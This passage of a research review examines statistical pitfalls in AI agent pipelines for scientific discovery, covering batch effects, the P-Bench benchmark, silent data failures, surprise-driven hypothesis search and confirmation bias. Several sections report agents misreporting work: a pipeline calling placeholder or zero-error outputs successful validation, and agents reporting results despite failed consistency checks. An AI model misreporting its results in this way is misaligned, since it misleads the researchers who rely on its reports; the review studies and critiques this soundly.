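A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Here the standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.92. The estimated difference in band gap stays the same, so a z-score of 2.0 (p ≈ 0.05) falls to 2.0 / 1.92 ≈ 1.04 (p ≈ 0.30), which is very little evidence of a difference.

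This full correction applies when the molecules in each batch either all have the feature or all lack it. If each batch has five molecules with the feature and five without, effects shared by the whole batch cancel out of the comparison. The design effect is then 1 − ρ = 0.7, and the z-score rises to 2.39. Including controls in every batch is therefore an easy way to protect a test from batch effects.

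Peivaste and colleagues say that ChemNavigator's validation batches typically included such controls. They also report an average diversity score of 0.717 for the generated molecules, where 0 means identical structural fingerprints. The problem may therefore be mild in their data, but structurally different molecules can still have similar energies, and the paper does not report a within-batch correlation. In the worst case, with the full factor of 1.92, the p-value for the conjugation rule would rise from about 0.00002 to between 0.02 and 0.03, and the rule would fail the system's second gate. The ether and carbonyl rules would still pass.

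*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) encountered the same problem with real data. Three language models reviewed the same code changes, and pooling all the reviews in the pilot data gave p = 0.044 for the effect of code quality. The p-value rose to 0.19 when the researchers accounted for reviews of the same change being related, and to 0.25 when they grouped changes by repository.

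Standard corrections for grouped data are less reliable when there are few groups. GYROval cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, the false positive rate is 8% to 12% instead of 5%. ChemNavigator had 20 cycles, so even a corrected p-value would have been somewhat too low.

### P-Bench and Fisher-R1

Choosing the wrong statistical test can cause as much trouble as a poor data summary. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that test whether agents can calculate p-values correctly. Each task provides a research question, a dataset and variable descriptions, but doesn't name a statistical method. The agent explores the data, writes and runs R code, and returns a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis (the assumption of no effect) at the 0.05 level.

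The tasks come from economics papers, cancer genomics papers and biostatistics course notes. To build the answer keys, an AI agent linked each published claim to its data and reran the reference analysis on a clean machine. The researchers took the p-value from the log of that run, dropped claims they could not reproduce, and had statisticians audit every task. They also planted errors in some datasets. The 222 tasks in the hard set either have a planted error or need a method with demanding assumptions, such as Cox regression for survival times.

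There are two scores. "Raw" counts correct decisions. "Strict" also requires the p-value to be close to the key, within 0.5 after conversion to a z-score. If the key is 0.03, for example, Strict accepts anything from about 0.008 up to 0.05. The table shows the average percentage over three attempts for five of the models tested:

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
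| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4's Raw score on the hard tasks was 58.3%, which is poor given that random guessing would get half of the decisions right, although this score also counts unreadable answers as wrong. Repeating the analysis wouldn't help much, because GPT-5.4 failed all three times on 32% of the hard tasks.

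Neither score directly measures how often an agent chose a valid method, because an agent can reach a similar p-value with the wrong test or a different p-value with a defensible test. Miao and colleagues classified the errors of only two small models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Coder and Fisher-R1, using one attempt per task. The Qwen model chose the wrong method on 50 of the 425 tasks. It failed to complete a usable analysis on another 185, so it chose the wrong method in about 21% of the analyses it completed.

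The paper gives no such breakdown for GPT-5.4, but it describes one of the model's mistakes in detail. The question was whether tumours with more mutations also have higher purity (the share of cancer cells in the sample). GPT-5.4 identified several extreme values but still fitted a straight line, and it reported a highly significant association that those few values had produced. Spearman's test, which replaces the values with their ranks so that extreme ones can't dominate, found no significant association. In a pipeline, the next agent would probably have received the p-value without the remark about extreme values.

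Fisher-R1 shows that training can reduce these errors. Miao and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-Coder and generated 8,642 practice tasks from simulated data, covering 27 methods. The model first learned from 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then went through reinforcement learning, where 90% of the reward depended on how close its p-value was to the correct one and 10% on whether it reached the correct decision. For the 7B model, the two stages together raised the Strict score on easy tasks from 36.3% to 65.7%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it only to 44.4%, and the worked analyses alone lowered it to 30.2%.

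Much of the improvement came from completing more analyses, as failures to complete one fell from 185 to 36. Wrong methods fell from 50 to 29, or from 21% to 7% of completed analyses. Fisher-R1-7B still failed the Strict standard on 213 tasks. It specified the model or study design wrongly in 78 of these (including the 29 wrong methods) and mishandled data problems in 65. The researchers found no cases where the calculation itself was wrong, given the choices behind it. On datasets with planted errors, the Strict score was only 23.1%, perhaps because just 60 of the practice tasks had such errors.

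Fisher-R1-14B and GPT-5.4 are roughly level on the Strict score, although the paper describes Fisher-R1-14B as outperforming GPT-5.4. Fisher-R1 is 0.5 points behind on easy tasks and 2.5 points ahead on hard ones, where each model's score varied by about 1.6 points between runs. That result is still impressive for a much smaller model that a hospital or laboratory could run on its own computers.

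Some of the practice questions included a hint about the study design, such as "The latency distribution is heavily right-skewed" for a question about server response times. Miao and colleagues don't report how much these hints helped. A large benefit would suggest that agents know the right methods but fail to recognize from the data when to use them. In that case, an early agent could help by including the study design in its summary.

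### The limits of answer keys

In both P-Bench and the practice tasks, only one analysis counts as correct. In the server example, the answer key uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and gives p = 0.018. Welch's t-test, which compares means, gives p = 0.071, and the researchers call the resulting conclusion wrong. But comparing means may suit someone who cares about total waiting time, or a design rule that predicts an average change in band gap.

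The answer key for a practice task is the result of running the standard method on the simulated data, so it may differ from the truth built into the simulation. When there is no real effect, about one key in twenty will still be "reject", and an agent gets full reward for reproducing that false positive. This is reasonable if the aim is to teach correct use of a method, but a high score doesn't mean that the agent's conclusions about the world are equally accurate.

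Competent analysts often disagree about real data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and their results varied about as much as those of human teams. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) differed in their control variables, choice of regression and method of computing standard errors. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that an AI reviewer judged 86% of reports to be sound, and that conclusions varied even among sound analyses. For questions like these, the range of results from several reasonable analyses is more informative than a comparison with a single answer key.

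Some answer keys are wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found values in one benchmark's answers that no reasonable query could produce. In another case, the benchmark marked all 178 of an agent's growth rates wrong because its key used percentages and the agent had given decimals. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a widely used benchmark of database questions, and the scores of 16 agents changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. P-Bench's audited keys should be more reliable than these, but its scores are best read as agreement with a good reference analysis. P-Bench also covers only single tests, so it doesn't measure how agents handle the 130 comparisons in a screen like ChemNavigator's.

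### Silent failures

Silent failures, where the code runs but returns a plausible wrong result, can be harder to find than a wrong choice of test, which is visible in the code. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its own plans and results, on 1,054 data analysis tasks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those cases it returned a normal-looking answer with no sign of a problem.

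One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the code paired each entry in one table with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another task, joining two tables removed a year of data without warning, because a standard join keeps only the rows that match in both.

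Defensive programming can hide errors in data summaries. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a model that looked for a column called "age" when the real name was "AGE_YRS". Because its code checked whether the column existed, it returned an average age of 0.0 instead of an error message. The model caught the mistake when it read the output, since a group of customers can't have an average age of zero. If the code had used the wrong column and returned a plausible value such as 43, reading the output would not have revealed the mistake.

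### Checks that catch them

The easiest checks test the structure of the data, and ordinary code can run them after every step. They compare column names with the table's actual columns and row counts with the number expected. For example, joining 200 molecules to their 200 calculations should give 200 rows. The two groups in a comparison should also add up to the size of the dataset, and this check would have flagged all six rows of ChemNavigator's main table.

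Yan and colleagues built checks of this kind into the software that runs an agent's code. The software rejects a join with no matching condition when both tables have several rows. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". If the agent has seen only a sample of the column, the software allows the filter, because the value might appear in the rest of the column.

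Silent failures fell from 405 to 289 with these checks and a better system for finding relevant data. Turning off only the checks raised the number to 377. Among delivered answers, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A row count can reveal a faulty join, but not that the agent should have excluded trial customers or used a different year.

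A second agent can catch some of these errors by recomputing the result from the raw data. It writes its own script from the original question, without seeing the first agent's code or summary. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs of the same model with the same settings, and recommends repeated runs with models from at least two providers. A disagreement needs investigating, but it may come from two defensible choices. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both agents may have made the same mistake.

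Matching a single number between two scripts is a weak check, because a wrong calculation can give the right answer by luck. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) compared both the answers and the underlying database queries with reference versions for 100 questions. Depending on the prompt, a small Claude model got 20 to 24 answers right, and between 46% and 59% of those came from a query that failed the paper's checks. These are small counts, 11 to 13 answers per prompt, and some of the references may be wrong because the questions came from a version of the BIRD benchmark. Still, it is safer to compare row counts and group means as well as the final figure, or to rerun both scripts on an altered copy of the data.

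Simulated data can test the whole analysis, including the choice of test. In the batch example, one could simulate 20 batches of ten molecules with a within-batch correlation of 0.3, give group X to every molecule in half of the batches, and set the effect of X to zero. A correct test should find p < 0.05 in about 5% of the simulations. A test that treats all 200 molecules as independent would find it in about 31%. A second simulation with a known effect, such as a drop of 0.4 eV, would show whether the analysis recovers that effect.

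Shuffling the real data is a common shortcut, but shuffling the group X labels among individual molecules breaks the link between X and the batches, which makes the faulty test appear to work. Shuffling the labels between whole batches preserves the problem. A simulation can also reveal only the errors its author thought to include. For example, Gu and colleagues note that their planted errors don't cover biased sampling.

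Agents can ignore warnings that their data is faulty. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that received faulty data from outside software. When warned that a result had failed a consistency check, the agents still reported it in 64.4% of cases. Telling them that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%.

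Taking the decision away from the agent worked more consistently. In the researchers' system, ordinary code examines every result and checks again if one fails. With faults in a quarter of the results, the agents answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without protection. Leaving a third of the tasks unanswered seems worth the reduction in errors for a pipeline whose rules will take up laboratory time.

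## How agents choose hypotheses and respond to contrary evidence

A pipeline with clean data and the right statistical test can still produce a bad rule if it tests the wrong hypotheses or keeps one that its own results contradict. An agent can't test every pattern (ChemNavigator's 130 features alone form 8,385 pairs), so it has to decide which ones are worth the computing time.

The simplest way for an agent to choose hypotheses is to follow the strongest patterns in the data, as ChemNavigator does at its first gate. Finding those patterns hardly requires a language model. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built an ordinary program that searches up to a million subgroups of a dataset in under ten minutes, whereas their agents need about 75 seconds per hypothesis. However, the program's statistics were shallow, and many of its findings were the same pattern in slightly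 different subgroups. The strongest patterns in a large screen also tend to be inflated by chance.

An agent can also choose hypotheses using the model's plausibility judgments, as Ara did when it picked its first type of bond. This filters out a lot of nonsense but also steers the search toward ideas already in textbooks.

AutoDiscovery, the main system in the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, looks for hypotheses where the data contradict the model's initial predictions.

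### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

The system receives a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. It handles each hypothesis in five steps:

1. One agent proposes an experiment on the data, and another writes a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
2. Before any code runs, the system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true. With GPT-4o, n is 30. The answers vary because the model generates text with some randomness.
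3. Agents write and run the analysis in Python, and other agents interpret and review the output.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks the same question another n times.
5. It converts the two sets of answers into a "prior" and a "posterior" belief and measures the distance between them.

Each belief takes the form of a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is how likely the data are to support the hypothesis. If the model answers "true" $k_1$ times before the results and $k_2$ times after, the two distributions are

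$$\text{prior} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_1,\; 1 + n - k_1)$$

$$\text{posterior} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_1 + k_2,\; 1 + 2n - k_1 - k_2)$$

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Suppose the model outputs "true" 24 of 30 times before the results and 3 of 30 times after. The prior mean is 25/32, or 0.78, and the posterior mean is 28/62, or 0.45. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and about 7.6 in this example. The system counts a surprise only if the mean crosses 0.5, as it does here.

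The surprises then guide a tree search. Every tested hypothesis is a node, and new hypotheses branch off from it, written with the results of all its ancestors in view. To decide where to branch next, the system gives each node H a score:

$$\frac{S(H)}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}}$$

S(H) is the number of surprises in the branch consisting of H and everything below it, N(H) is the number of visits to that branch, and C is a constant. The first term raises the score of branches that have produced surprises, and the second raises the score of branches with few visits. Take a branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits and another with 1 in 4, under a parent with 24 visits. With C = 0.5, the scores are about 0.58 and 0.88, so the system explores the second branch even though its surprise rate is slightly lower. With C = 0, it would choose the first.

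Agarwal and colleagues gave the system 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. With GPT-4o, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. With o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, a greedy search that always followed the best branch did as well as the system.

Human participants were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses found this way, compared with 11% when the search used the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising. The paper calls the participants domain experts, but they only needed a master's degree or PhD in a broad technical or scientific field, and the typical participant rated 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes. The 67% is also higher than the figure for any of the three familiarity groups (64%, 66% and 62%), which can't happen with an ordinary average over all ratings. Still, the gap between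 67% and 11% is too large for these problems to explain.

### Why a surprise may be false

A surprise shows only that the model's answers changed, which can happen by chance with yes-or-no questions. If the model answers "true" 16 times out of 30 before the results and 13 times after, the mean falls from 0.53 to 0.48, crossing 0.5, and the system counts a surprise. A model that answered at random both times would often produce a difference that big. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues report that many hypotheses lie near this boundary. They replaced the all-or-nothing count with a graded one and gave the model five possible answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", plus the option not to comment.

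The formula also has no term for the amount of data. Thirty answers based on 80 rows have the same weight as thirty based on 80,000, unless the model takes the number of rows into account when it answers. The revised version lets the user set a weight for the evidence, but the user has to know what weight to choose.

Mistakes can also produce surprises. For example, an analysis that treats −1 placeholders as real band gaps may well contradict established chemistry, and a search that rewards surprises will then return to that part of the data. Agarwal and colleagues examined 175 analyses of one dataset and judged that 98% followed the experimental plan, but an analysis that follows its plan can still use bad values or the wrong test.

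Even with perfect data and a sound test, surprising results are wrong more often than expected ones. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. For a hypothesis that had a 50% chance of being true, a positive result is right 94% of the time. If the chance was only 10%, this falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

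Surprising negative results can be less reliable than surprising positive ones. If a hypothesis had a 90% chance of being true and the test finds nothing, there is still about a 65% chance that the hypothesis is true and the test missed the effect. This matters for AutoDiscovery because more of its surprises went from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way. These figures assume that the prior is accurate, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o's answers give accurate priors.

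Surprise is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to look, but a surprising finding needs stronger evidence than an expected one. Agarwal and colleagues describe surprise as a proxy for novelty and warn that the system can produce spurious findings without human oversight.

### Tests that fit the hypothesis

An agent has to choose a test that could prove its hypothesis wrong. Suppose it writes ten new molecules with an ether to check whether ethers raise the HOMO, and eight of them have a HOMO above the library's average. This 80% rate isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis, because if eight out of ten new molecules without an ether are also above the average, the ether made no difference. The agent can only find this out by testing molecules without an ether too.

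Psychologists call the tendency to look for support for one's current idea *confirmation bias*. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". But the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and 8, 10, 12 fits both rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", but this eliminates the wrong guess because those numbers go up by one.

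*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar game with 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd numbers", and five starting triples for each. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. A test was *compatible* if the triple fitted the model's own guess and *incompatible* if it didn't. The paper measures confirmation bias as the ratio of total incompatible tests to total compatible tests, so a lower ratio means more bias.

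The paper's eleven models are eight different models, three of which (all Qwen3) were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. With standard instructions, all eleven versions had a ratio below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72. They found the hidden rule in 6% to 73% of games.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. "Think-in-Opposites" told the model to take one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" asked it to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't, and replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels DAX and MED. The table gives the results for the six reasoning models:

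| Model | Success, standard | Success, Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal | Ratio, standard | Ratio, Opposites | Ratio, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
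| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The average increase in success from prompting given in the abstract, from 42% to 56%, matches only the six reasoning models. Across all eleven models, the average rises from 32% to 41% with Think-in-Opposites and to 37% with Dual-Goal. For models without step-by-step reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered the average from 19% to 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ChemNavigator, improved by four games out of 80.

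It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from reducing the bias. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games, but switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Success also rose and the ratio fell in the other two Qwen3 models. QwQ-32B did better with Think-in-Opposites although its ratio hardly changed. Some models also wrote much more under the new instructions, and the extra length alone may have helped.

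Compatible tests aren't always a sign of bias, because they can refute a guess that is broader than the truth, as later psychologists pointed out. If ethers raise the HOMO only when attached to an aromatic ring, the best test of "ethers raise the HOMO" is another molecule with an ether attached somewhere else. The ratio works as a measure in this game because most of the hidden rules are broad. A design rule may be too broad or too narrow, so an agent needs both compatible and incompatible tests.

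Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to instill the better habits through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. They collected 72,000 test rounds from models given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then trained Qwen3 models to produce the same responses without it. The 8B model succeeded nearly three times as often after training on the 32B model's rounds, though part of this gain came from learning from a stronger model.

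The training partly carried over to other tasks. In a game about working out which objects switch on a machine, the trained models improved but still did worse than untrained models given the instruction. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, training raised the share that the 8B model eventually solved from 33% to 60% when it could retry after wrong answers. The 32B model's gains in maths were too small to distinguish from chance. The model was told each time that its answer was wrong, which is feedback that a pipeline working on a new material doesn't get.

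### Unused evidence

Models can overreact to evidence they are shown. In the February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its initial belief was 0.96. After they gave it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, although evenly balanced evidence is a poor reason to abandon a well-founded belief. AutoDiscovery therefore uses a formula to combine the prior and the new answers, which gave 0.74 in this case.

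Agents that have to gather their own evidence often seem to have the opposite problem. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or training a model to predict a material's properties. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the layout of a circuit. Planning how to synthesise a molecule fell in between.

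To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues sampled logs from these runs and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to annotate them in two passes. Claude first labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment or commitment to an answer. It then linked the steps, for example where evidence contradicted a hypothesis. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for predefined patterns. For instance, they counted evidence as ignored if it had no link to any later judgment or hypothesis.

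| Pattern | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| It ignored at least one piece of evidence | 68% |
| It left at least one hypothesis untested | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

One agent proposed a molecule whose simulated spectrum showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed one from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway. In another run, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file it needed, attributed the resulting errors to the heating rate, and never revised any of its six hypotheses.

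The examples are convincing, but the percentages are harder to interpret. They come from 626 logs, not all 25,000 runs. The denominators also include logs where no contrary evidence turned up, for example because the agent's first hypothesis was right, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how often agents change their minds when they should.

The 68% is probably too high as a measure of poor reasoning. Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files, and a single unused output was enough to put a log in this category. This may be why the rate was higher for tasks with a known procedure (82%) than for those that required the agent to infer something hidden (60%), even though the agents did best on the former. Claude also saw only 20 messages at a time and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, so it would have missed cases where an agent used evidence much later. In the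 paper's main example of ignored evidence, an agent retrieved 20 candidate molecules, including the correct one, and then guessed other structures. The agent used the list poorly but did not quite ignore it, since it referred to the list twice and said it would focus on the methyl esters, which include the answer.

Three experts checked Claude's coding on 25 logs and agreed with 95.7% of its labels and links. This supports the links Claude drew, but the count of ignored evidence depends on the links it left out. The share of logs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence is 4% in the appendix text but 41% in the appendix table. The table fits the overall figure of 26% much better.

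A separate experiment, which doesn't depend on the coding, gives stronger evidence that agents have trouble recovering from a bad line of reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run, then let an agent continue. When the task was to identify ions or a molecule, agents benefited from a successful run only when they received almost all of it. Starting from almost all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. At least for the ions, part of this drop may have occurred because the replay repeated every action and so used up some of the limited solution the agent had to test. An agent in a pipeline often starts from another agent's nearly finished work, and these results suggest that it will rarely succeed if that work has gone wrong.

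Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model can't fix these problems on its own. In their statistical model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of software for only 1.5%. But they compared just two agent designs, which differed mainly in how the agent formatted its actions. Think-in-Opposites changes only the instructions, yet it affected which tests the reasoning models chose. The conclusion may also depend on the models, since this study, the number game and AutoDiscovery's experiments included no models released in 2026.

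### Failures reported as successes

An agent can also describe a failed test as a success. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a pipeline of six agents. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code wrote the programs and papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation.

Some of the failed work produced output that looked like a result but contained no information. One program reported an average prediction error of exactly zero, and another used a placeholder instead of the real reward signal. The system described such outputs as successful validation of the hypothesis. In another case, it went on to test its hypothesis even though the standard method used for comparison had scored 95% below published results, which made the comparison meaningless.

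Ordinary code can easily detect some of these failures. An error of exactly zero on real data usually means that the program compared the predictions with themselves or that the answer leaked into the input. A pipeline could stop when it finds such an error, or a baseline far below its published score, and require an explanation before any agent writes a conclusion.

Trehan and Chopra suggest that the overconfidence comes from training on human feedback, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful more than for being sceptical. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing models with different training. Their four attempts are also too few to estimate how often the problem occurs.

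The fourth attempt went better. It aimed to detect attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules by measuring how much the chatbot's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. When the first experiments showed that this didn't work, the system investigated why. It found that well-trained chatbots refuse such requests in nearly identical words, so the method wrongly classifies the prompts as harmless. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the resulting paper. This was a good response to a negative result, but the two researchers had chosen the idea and toned down overoptimistic claims in the draft, so the published paper doesn't show how the pipeline would have presented the finding on its own.

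## From a statistical association to a design rule

A design rule can be useless even if the agent calculated the underlying difference correctly, tested it fairly and reported it honestly, usually because the agent overinterpreted the result. It may claim a stronger kind of relationship than it found, such as a cause instead of a correlation, or extend the result too widely, such as from 30 materials to all materials. An overinterpretation may turn out to be true, but nobody has yet tested the part that goes beyond the analysis.

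### A real difference that is no use for design

The earlier example of two-ring and four-ring molecules showed how unequal subgroups can make a chemical group appear to have an effect. A larger example shows how to detect the problem. Suppose a dataset has 200 compounds, half of them with a chemical group X. The band gap averages 2.4 eV in compounds with large ring systems and 3.2 eV in those with small ones, whether or not they have X. But 80 of the 100 compounds with X have large rings, compared with only 20 of the 100 without it. The mean gaps are therefore

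$$\text{with X: } 0.8 \times 2.4 + 0.2 \times 3.2 = 2.56 \text{ eV}$$

$$\text{without X: } 0.2 \times 2.4 + 0.8 \times 3.2 = 3.04 \text{ eV}$$

The difference of 0.48 eV is real, and significance testing will not rule it out. If gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 eV within each ring size, the p-value is below one in a billion and Cohen's d is about −1.1, close to the figure for ChemNavigator's carbonyl rule. But if a chemist adds X to a small-ring compound with a gap of 3.2 eV, the gap will not change.

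Ring size is a *confounder* here because it affects the band gap and differs between the two groups. Someone choosing from a catalogue of similar compounds could still use the association, since picking those with X would give lower gaps on average. But the association doesn't justify adding X to a compound to lower its gap.

*Stratification* reveals the problem by making the comparison separately within each ring size:

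| | With X | Without X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rings | 2.4 eV (80 compounds) | 2.4 eV (20 compounds) | 0 |
| Small rings | 3.2 eV (20 compounds) | 3.2 eV (80 compounds) | 0 |
| All | 2.56 eV | 3.04 eV | −0.48 eV |

The stratified estimate averages the differences within the strata, weighted by stratum size. In real data it wouldn't be exactly zero. With the same standard deviation of 0.3 eV, its 95% margin of error would be about 0.10 eV, so the data could rule out a large effect of X but not a small one.

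Stratification works only if the right variable is in the table. Each stratum must also contain compounds with and without X, so stratifying by ring size can't help if every compound with X has large rings. Stratifying by many variables at once is also impractical, since ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 strata, far more than the 200 compounds can fill. An agent shouldn't stratify by a variable that X changes. If X flattens the molecule and flatness lowers the gap, comparing only equally flat molecules would hide a real effect.

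*Matched pairs* avoid most of these difficulties. The agent takes a compound without X, writes a version that differs only in having X, and calculates or measures both. The rest of the molecule is the same within each pair, including ring size and features that nobody recorded. The estimate is the mean of the within-pair differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

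Comparing pairs also requires fewer compounds. In the example, the gap has an overall standard deviation of about 0.44 eV in each group. If the two gaps in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, about 30 pairs would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 eV four times out of five. Comparing unrelated compounds would require about 300 in each group for the same chance of detection.

Each pair compares X with whatever replaces it in the other version, such as hydrogen or a methyl group, so the rule should name the replacement. It's also better to draw the starting compounds at random from a list, because an agent that chooses them itself may pick the ones where it expects X to work.

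### What a rule adds to a finding

"Compounds with X have lower band gaps" becomes a design rule by gaining an intervention, a size, a range of application and some assumptions about other rules. Each addition needs its own test:

| Addition | Example | Test | Result that counts against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Adding X lowers the gap | Matched pairs that differ only in X | The mean difference is close to zero |
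| Size | by 0.3 eV | A confidence interval for the mean difference, compared with the smallest useful change | The interval includes changes too small to matter |
| Range | in any aromatic compound | Pairs from other families of compounds and other conditions | The effect shrinks or reverses in some of them |
| Combination | including compounds that already have group Z | Four versions of each compound: neither group, X only, Z only and both | The effect of both differs from the sum of the separate effects |

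The effect on individual compounds can differ widely from the average. If the mean change in the gap is −0.3 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.3 eV, the gap will rise in about one compound in six. Anyone planning to make a single compound needs to know this, so the rule should include the spread as well as the mean.

For the combination test, the quantity to estimate is the interaction, where g is the band gap of each version:

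$$(g_{\text{both}} - g_{\text{Z only}}) - (g_{\text{X only}} - g_{\text{neither}})$$

The interaction between X and Z is zero if X has the same effect with and without Z. Estimating it as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many starting compounds, because it involves four uncertain values instead of two. ChemNavigator's advice on combining ethers and carbonyls used a HOMO shift in place of one of these band gaps.

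### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many rules also include a mechanism. A correct mechanism predicts where the rule will stop working, but a wrong one may predict the wrong limits. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls the second case "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and looked for it in 28 runs of coding agents on a particle physics problem.

The agents had to use a simulation of a single light detector buried in ice to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons (heavier relatives of the electron) from electrons passing 10 to 25 metres away. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so the light from one short stretch of its path arrives at almost the same time. An electron starts a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.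 At 10 metres, the average share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Eulig counted a run as a case if the agent's result held up on its own data but its explanation either contradicted those data or went beyond the conditions it had tested. The counts varied with the instructions:

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
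| Five required steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula for the working measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background information with one false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The conference's online abstract of *Position* gives the Gemini total as 4 of 8. The full paper's total differs, probably because of a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reported near-complete separation at 10 metres. Eulig recalculated the separation from the run's own data and found it barely better than chance, so the full paper classes the run as a plain failure rather than a right answer.

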